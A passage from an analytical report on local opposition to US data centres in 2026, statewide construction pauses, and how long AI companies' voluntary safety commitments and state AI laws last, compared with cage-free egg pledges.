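| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Most of these are minimum figures. A delayed project may still go ahead, so Data Center Watch's totals should be larger than Heatmap's for the same months, and they are. Heatmap's figures imply about $130 billion of cancellations in the first half of 2026, while Data Center Watch's two quarters add up to $198 billion. (Adding them may count some delayed projects twice.)

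The difference between Heatmap and Relae is harder to explain. Both counted cancellations from July to September, but Heatmap found about $130 billion, twice Relae's total. According to Heatmap News, only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so the total depends heavily on how a researcher treats the rest and on a few very large projects. These firms also sell information about projects or the political risks around them, which gives them a commercial reason to look for opposition, though not necessarily to exaggerate it.

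### Cancelled after opposition, or because of it

Data centre projects fail for many reasons besides local opposition. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cites a Bloomberg estimate that between a third and a half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would be late or never open. It lists chip shortages and a lack of electricity ahead of local opposition. A developer that withdraws because it can't get enough power may do so after a heated public meeting, and a tracker could then record the withdrawal as a victory for the residents.

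Some proposals were never very serious, because developers often ask for grid connections in several places before choosing one. In Texas, the grid operator was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record demand on its network, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026). When the utility company Exelon began screening out weak applicants, its forecast of data centre demand fell by 40% for reasons unrelated to protests.

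Relae's breakdown helps separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 cancelled projects, seven by refusing an application and four by banning data centres through zoning. An official refusal leaves a record of who stopped the project and why. In the other five cases the developer withdrew, perhaps because it expected to lose the vote, or perhaps because of other problems. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how Natelli Investments withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications in Wake County, North Carolina.

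Heatmap News also reports that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, but some of them might have been cancelled anyway. If, hypothetically, 30% of similar projects collapse when nobody objects, opposition would account for only 20 of the 50 percentage points. It could account for even less if residents are more likely to fight badly planned projects. The share cancelled is also lower than half by value, because roughly $1 trillion of investment faced opposition in October, compared with the $260 billion cancelled. Many of those disputes were still undecided.

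Even allowing for all this, residents have stopped some projects. One firm counted eleven official refusals or bans in three months, which is more than the campaigns against frontier training have achieved in three years.

### Why residents win, and why Saline didn't

A data centre needs permits, as a reactor does and a training run does not, so delay helps its opponents. Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal points out in The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* that operators spend heavily before they get permission. A community can threaten a $10 billion project while it is still being planned.

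The harm is also easy to see and to trace to one building. Residents can point to a substation, a water supply or an electricity bill, and Pi and colleagues found that such traceable harm helped campaigners early in a dispute. Opposition also crosses party lines, so a councillor from either party can vote against a data centre without offending her own side. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which more than 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, a larger share than opposed a nuclear power plant.

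Finally, the developer can usually build somewhere else, so a refusal harms it less and it has less reason to keep fighting. This also makes the victory smaller for anyone who wants less AI.

Developers can sometimes get around a local authority's refusal by suing. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a $16 billion data centre. (Fortune says residents voted against it, but the board made the decision.) The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project proceed in return for money for fire services, farmland protection and other local purposes.

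The site is now Stargate Michigan, which will serve OpenAI and Oracle. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to date the start of its first building to May 2026 and its third to October. The township had fewer than 3,000 residents and faced a costly legal fight with a much richer opponent. Pressuring a company through a public authority only works if the authority can afford to defend its decision. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that other developers have begun to challenge local refusals in court and have won some cases.

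### The statewide pauses

A state can defend itself better than a township can. By August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, and governors had begun to act as well. News reports sometimes described these measures as broader than they were:

| State | What happened | What it covers | Main gaps |
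|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Legislature passed a moratorium, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it | Nothing | – |
| New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July 2026 | State permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year | Smaller sites, and applications already complete |
| Texas | Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on 3 August 2026 and widened it on 21 September | Approval of new grid connections until an audit is complete, then environmental permits too | Projects already approved, and some areas outside the main grid |

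New York's was the first statewide moratorium to take effect. Hochul imposed it before the legislature's own, broader bill had reached her, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), though Higgins calls it a bill in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*. The moratorium was a fairly small concession for Hochul. Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the largest data centres had not been going to New York anyway. Mills had more to lose in Maine, where a moratorium would have blocked a project in a town that was struggling after its mill closed.

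Texas matters much more, because it is the second-largest American market for data centres. Reason reported that Governor Abbott had halted all new construction, but WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) describes only a pause in approving connections to the main grid, which did not cover projects with their own power plants or places such as El Paso. About 300 large projects could face delays, while many others fell outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The September extension to environmental permits, reported in Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026), may have covered some of the projects with their own power plants, since a new gas plant normally needs such a permit.

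A year earlier, Abbott had been courting the industry. Since then, a June poll had found that 56% of Texas voters opposed a data centre in their community, and he was facing a closer election than Texas Republicans usually do. Political mediation theory would predict this shift. But the grid was under real strain, and an official indifferent to protesters might also have wanted an audit.

### Do blocked sites slow frontier AI?

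Construction figures show little lasting effect from residents' opposition so far. Cleanview found that developers began work on 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September 2026, 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. October was the second-busiest month on record. Three buildings for Anthropic, Microsoft, and OpenAI with Oracle made up over a third of October's total, so the companies that residents might most have slowed were still getting sites.

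It is too early to rule out a larger effect. A project cancelled in 2026 might not have broken ground until 2027, so its absence won't show in the figures yet. Heatmap counts $260 billion in cancelled projects, about a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that Cleanview estimates for all data centres started in 2026. If most of the cancelled projects were real and nobody replaced them, growth would slow noticeably.

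Some blocked projects will move elsewhere. The data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment to other states. But moving takes time. If a developer plans ten equal sites, loses two and needs an extra 18 months to replace each of them, its sites will open 3.6 months late on average. Its next model might still be on time, because the company can prioritize training at the other eight sites and make customers wait. Blocked sites therefore probably reduce the supply of AI services before they reduce frontier training.

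Blocking a data centre site may not reduce total computing capacity if some other shortage is holding companies back. When chips are scarce, a developer that loses one site can send the same chips to another. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that companies worldwide leased a record 18 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the third quarter, so demand had not weakened.

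Relocation gets harder as more places refuse. By November 2026, governors or governors-elect in nine states had imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview found that those states held 41% of planned American capacity. Leading House Democrats were by then calling for a national moratorium, which would limit developers to sites they already had or sites abroad. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes such pauses, told Higgins that pauses could push construction overseas. Residents abroad are also resisting. The research firm STL Partners estimates that opposition has disrupted $42 billion of projects in Europe, and residents of one district of Seoul had protested for 172 days by mid-August.

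One advantage of a national moratorium on new data centres over pressing a single developer to pause is that it would bind all American developers at once. But it would affect them unequally, because companies with large data centres already running could carry on training, while those still waiting for permits could not catch up.

### What residents want

Most opponents of data centres aren't campaigning about frontier AI. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres by whether they were for or against them, then grouped the arguments against. The largest group, at 42.8%, concerned resources such as water and electricity. Another 34.2% concerned secrecy and how officials chose sites. General political opposition made up 13%, and the accountability of politicians and companies made up 8%. Loss of control over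 AI did not form a group of its own.

The study is a poor measure of how many people object to data centres, because Reddit users aren't typical of people who live near a proposed one and the researchers' rules counted any report of a rejected project as a post against data centres. It is better evidence of why people object, and their reasons match those governors have given when announcing pauses.

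Because their aims differ, residents and safety campaigners would accept different concessions. A developer can meet many residents' objections by paying for its own power supply, using less water or choosing another county. None of this would satisfy someone who fears superintelligence, because a better-designed data centre can train the same model. Safety campaigners who join a local fight may therefore find that their allies settle and stop fighting, as Saline Township's board did.

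The two groups still share some interests, including an interest in information about data centres. WTOP News reports that neither Texas nor the federal government keeps a database of them, and that Abbott's audit will make developers disclose who owns each site and how much power it uses. Abbott ordered the audit to protect the grid, but anyone who later wanted to check whether developers were keeping to a pause would need much the same information.

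## Whether concessions last

Campaigners who win a promise from an AI developer usually can't check whether it is kept as easily as residents who stop a data centre can see whether anyone builds it later. The developer can also take the promise back.

Luders's two costs help explain why companies back out of promises. Once a company has conceded, campaigners disperse and reporters lose interest, so breaking the promise later costs less than refusing to make it would have. Keeping it may also become more expensive, because rivals that promised nothing are winning customers. Suppose a company makes a promise that costs $20 million a year to avoid a campaign that would have cost it $60 million. If the same campaigners could do only $10 million of damage three years later, the company would save money by backing out.

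A company may be able to abandon a concession without saying so. If the promise was vague, the company can do very little and still claim to be keeping it, and a promise that nobody monitors can lapse unnoticed. The study of 43 AI disputes found that enforcement mattered most after campaigners had already won in law.

### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after the employee revolt over Project Maven. They included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reports. The new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for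 weapons* (2025). The privacy group EPIC called this a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

Google said that the technology had evolved rapidly and that democracies should lead in AI. Bicheno (2025) points out in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* that Google's blog post didn't highlight the pledge's removal. Journalists still noticed within a day, so poor monitoring was not the problem. Nothing bound Google to the pledge, and by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some military or intelligence work. Still, the pledge lasted more than six years, and Google cited its principles when it dropped out of bidding for the JEDI contract in 2018.

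Anthropic's promise to pause didn't last as long. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. No campaign is known to have won the promise, so it may not count as a concession, but it was closer than most company policies to what PauseAI wants.

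Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The US government had also shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was also a factor, according to Firstpost.

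Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The critics have a strong point, because a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very hard. But the promise had always been weaker than it sounded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote an earlier version of the policy that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

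Anthropic says that the policy, while it lasted, pushed the company to develop filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Under this version, Anthropic also sets itself safety goals and grades its own progress, but it doesn't treat the goals as binding.

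### Promises made to governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

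These scores measure disclosure as much as compliance, since a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it got no credit. Companies have an obvious reason not to describe their defences against theft. Other scores overstate what the companies did. Labelling averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no images or audio passed automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their word, and some commitments, such as the one to "protecting children", were too vague to check.

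At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Anthropic signed, and its decision to drop its own promise to pause is hard to reconcile with that commitment. Signatories were supposed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, but eight of the 20 hadn't by that November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

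Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that published one, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A low score means that outsiders have little to hold the company to. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as pausing. A low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promise, because the Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds.

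### What happens when companies revise their frameworks

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared these frameworks before and after 12 revisions by seven developers. The revisions weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of the roughly 540 commitments in the older versions, or about 43%. If each revision affected a random 43% of commitments, about a third would survive two revisions intact.

Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments that companies added. With those included, slightly under half of all changes weakened a commitment.

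For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of its changes. These accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes on a strict test, and 30% on a lenient test that accepts a mention of the general kind of commitment. On the strict test, they left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In the same revision, it removed an example from one threshold, which had cited a doubling of the pace of AI research as a substantial acceleration.

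Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and no second person independently checked the coding, so small differences between companies deserve little weight. The general pattern of weakening is more believable, because other models also classified most changes in a sample as weakenings.

### Whether laws last longer

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the promises the law enforces can get weaker without any change to the law. Illinois's audits have the same weakness.

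SB 53 hasn't visibly made revisions more open. Companies failed to identify 60% of changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. There is also no sign so far that companies promise less now that the state can fine them for breaking a promise, since the share of weakenings was 78% before and 72% after. With only eight revisions, neither comparison can show much.

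Public rules in general have a mixed record:

| Commitment | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge, June 2018 | Google | Google removed it after six years and eight months |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, September 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic removed it after two years and five months |
| President Biden's order on AI, October 2023 | Any later president | Trump rescinded it after 15 months |
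| Colorado's AI law, May 2024 | Legislature and governor | The state postponed it, then replaced it with a weaker law before it took effect |
| EU duties on frontier developers, 2024 | EU lawmakers | The Commission left the main duties alone when it proposed delaying rules for high-risk uses |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 | Legislature and governor | The governor obtained a weaker text within six months |
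| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Legislature and governor | It took effect in January 2026 |

Biden's executive order ended sooner than either company promise. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary 2023 White House commitments formally remained in place after it ended. Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders because a legislature has to vote in public and campaigners have time to organise, as they did against preemption. But a statute can still be undone before it takes effect, as Colorado's was.

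The laws that have lasted lost major provisions before the governors signed them, including New York's ban on unsafe releases and California's duty of care. Developers fight hardest against the laws that would cost them most, so the laws that survive tend to be ones they can accept. SB 53's survival therefore doesn't show that a law limiting training would be as likely to survive.

It is too early to judge enforcement. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months and the European Commission's power to fine frontier developers for four. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the law's main duties. Outsiders won't see all the evidence, because the quarterly reports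 on internal AI use that developers must write under the California and New York laws are confidential, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

A signed agreement with a public authority may be a useful middle course. OpenAI presumably can't drop the terms it agreed to with California's attorney general in 2025 as easily as Anthropic dropped its pause, because he could sue the company.

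### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have much better figures on whether companies keep their promises. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that The Humane League founded in 2016, presses food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens and then tracks whether they do. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025).

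Public tracking is meant to keep pressure on companies after a campaign ends. The groups ask companies to publish the share of their eggs that is cage-free, and 85 global companies reported progress in 2024. The groups also name companies that fall behind. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) has a "Hall of Fame", which includes Hershey and Campbell's, and a "Hall of Shame" for companies such as Land O'Lakes that removed their policies. Tracking probably helps, but the 92% figure doesn't show how much, because it doesn't compare tracked pledges with untracked ones. Some companies also had a legal reason to switch, because several American states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.

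The figure has other weaknesses. It comes from the campaigners and counts pledges rather than hens, so a small café chain can count as much as a supermarket. Companies that chose early deadlines may also have been the most committed. More than 1,000 further pledges fell due in 2025, and in January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) named Krispy Kreme and Shake Shack among the restaurant companies that had not reported meeting theirs. The supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

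Global companies have been worst at keeping their cage-free egg pledges in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release, lists ten companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but have not confirmed doing so in Asia. Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries, and Unilever has said that it will end its global commitment. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels were in line with its pledge in 2025, but none in Greater China. IHG made the same promise in both places, so its sincerity can't explain the gap. Cage-free eggs are harder to buy in much of Asia, and companies may also expect less trouble there if they break their pledges.

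AI campaigners could copy this method for promises that outsiders can observe. Anyone can see on release day whether a new model comes with a safety report, much as a company can count its cage-free eggs. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers define what safety means, test themselves against their own standards and interpret the results. If a developer never pauses, outsiders can't tell whether its models were safe or its tests were too easy. Keeping such a promise could also lose a developer its whole position in the market, a risk a food company doesn't take when it pays more for eggs.

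The comparison would be closer if AI developers were independently inspected. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). But Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's reviews would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

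### Whether pressure makes a company easier to move next time

A concession that fades could still help later campaigners if it leaves the company more willing to listen. The best evidence on this comes from McDonnell and colleagues, who studied 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. They scored each company from −1 to +1 on how it treated shareholder proposals about social issues. A company scored −1 if it asked regulators for permission to exclude all of them and +1 if it agreed to all of them.

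They then matched 121 cases in which a company had started a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on social responsibility with similar companies that had done neither. From the year before the change to the year after, the first group's score improved by 0.23 relative to the second's. The gap was still 0.21 four years later. No company in the sample abandoned its report or committee, so these changes lasted better than most AI promises have.

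Most of the gap opened because the matched companies became less receptive. Their score fell by about 0.15, while the score of companies with new reports or committees rose by less than 0.1. Independent ratings of the companies' social responsibility didn't improve. Activists seem to have gained a better hearing without much change in what the companies did, which counts as access rather than implementation on the ladder of outcomes.

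Pressure does not reliably make companies more receptive. The most resistant companies received more than twice as many shareholder proposals a year as the most receptive ones (1.46 against 0.63), although activists may have targeted companies that were already resistant.

Developers' safety frameworks and committees resemble the reports and committees in this study, and critics can use them in the same way, as PauseAI did with Google's Seoul promise. Google's employees could not use the weapons pledge this way in 2026 because Google had already dropped it. Campaigners therefore have some reason to defend even a weak promise when a company proposes to remove it.
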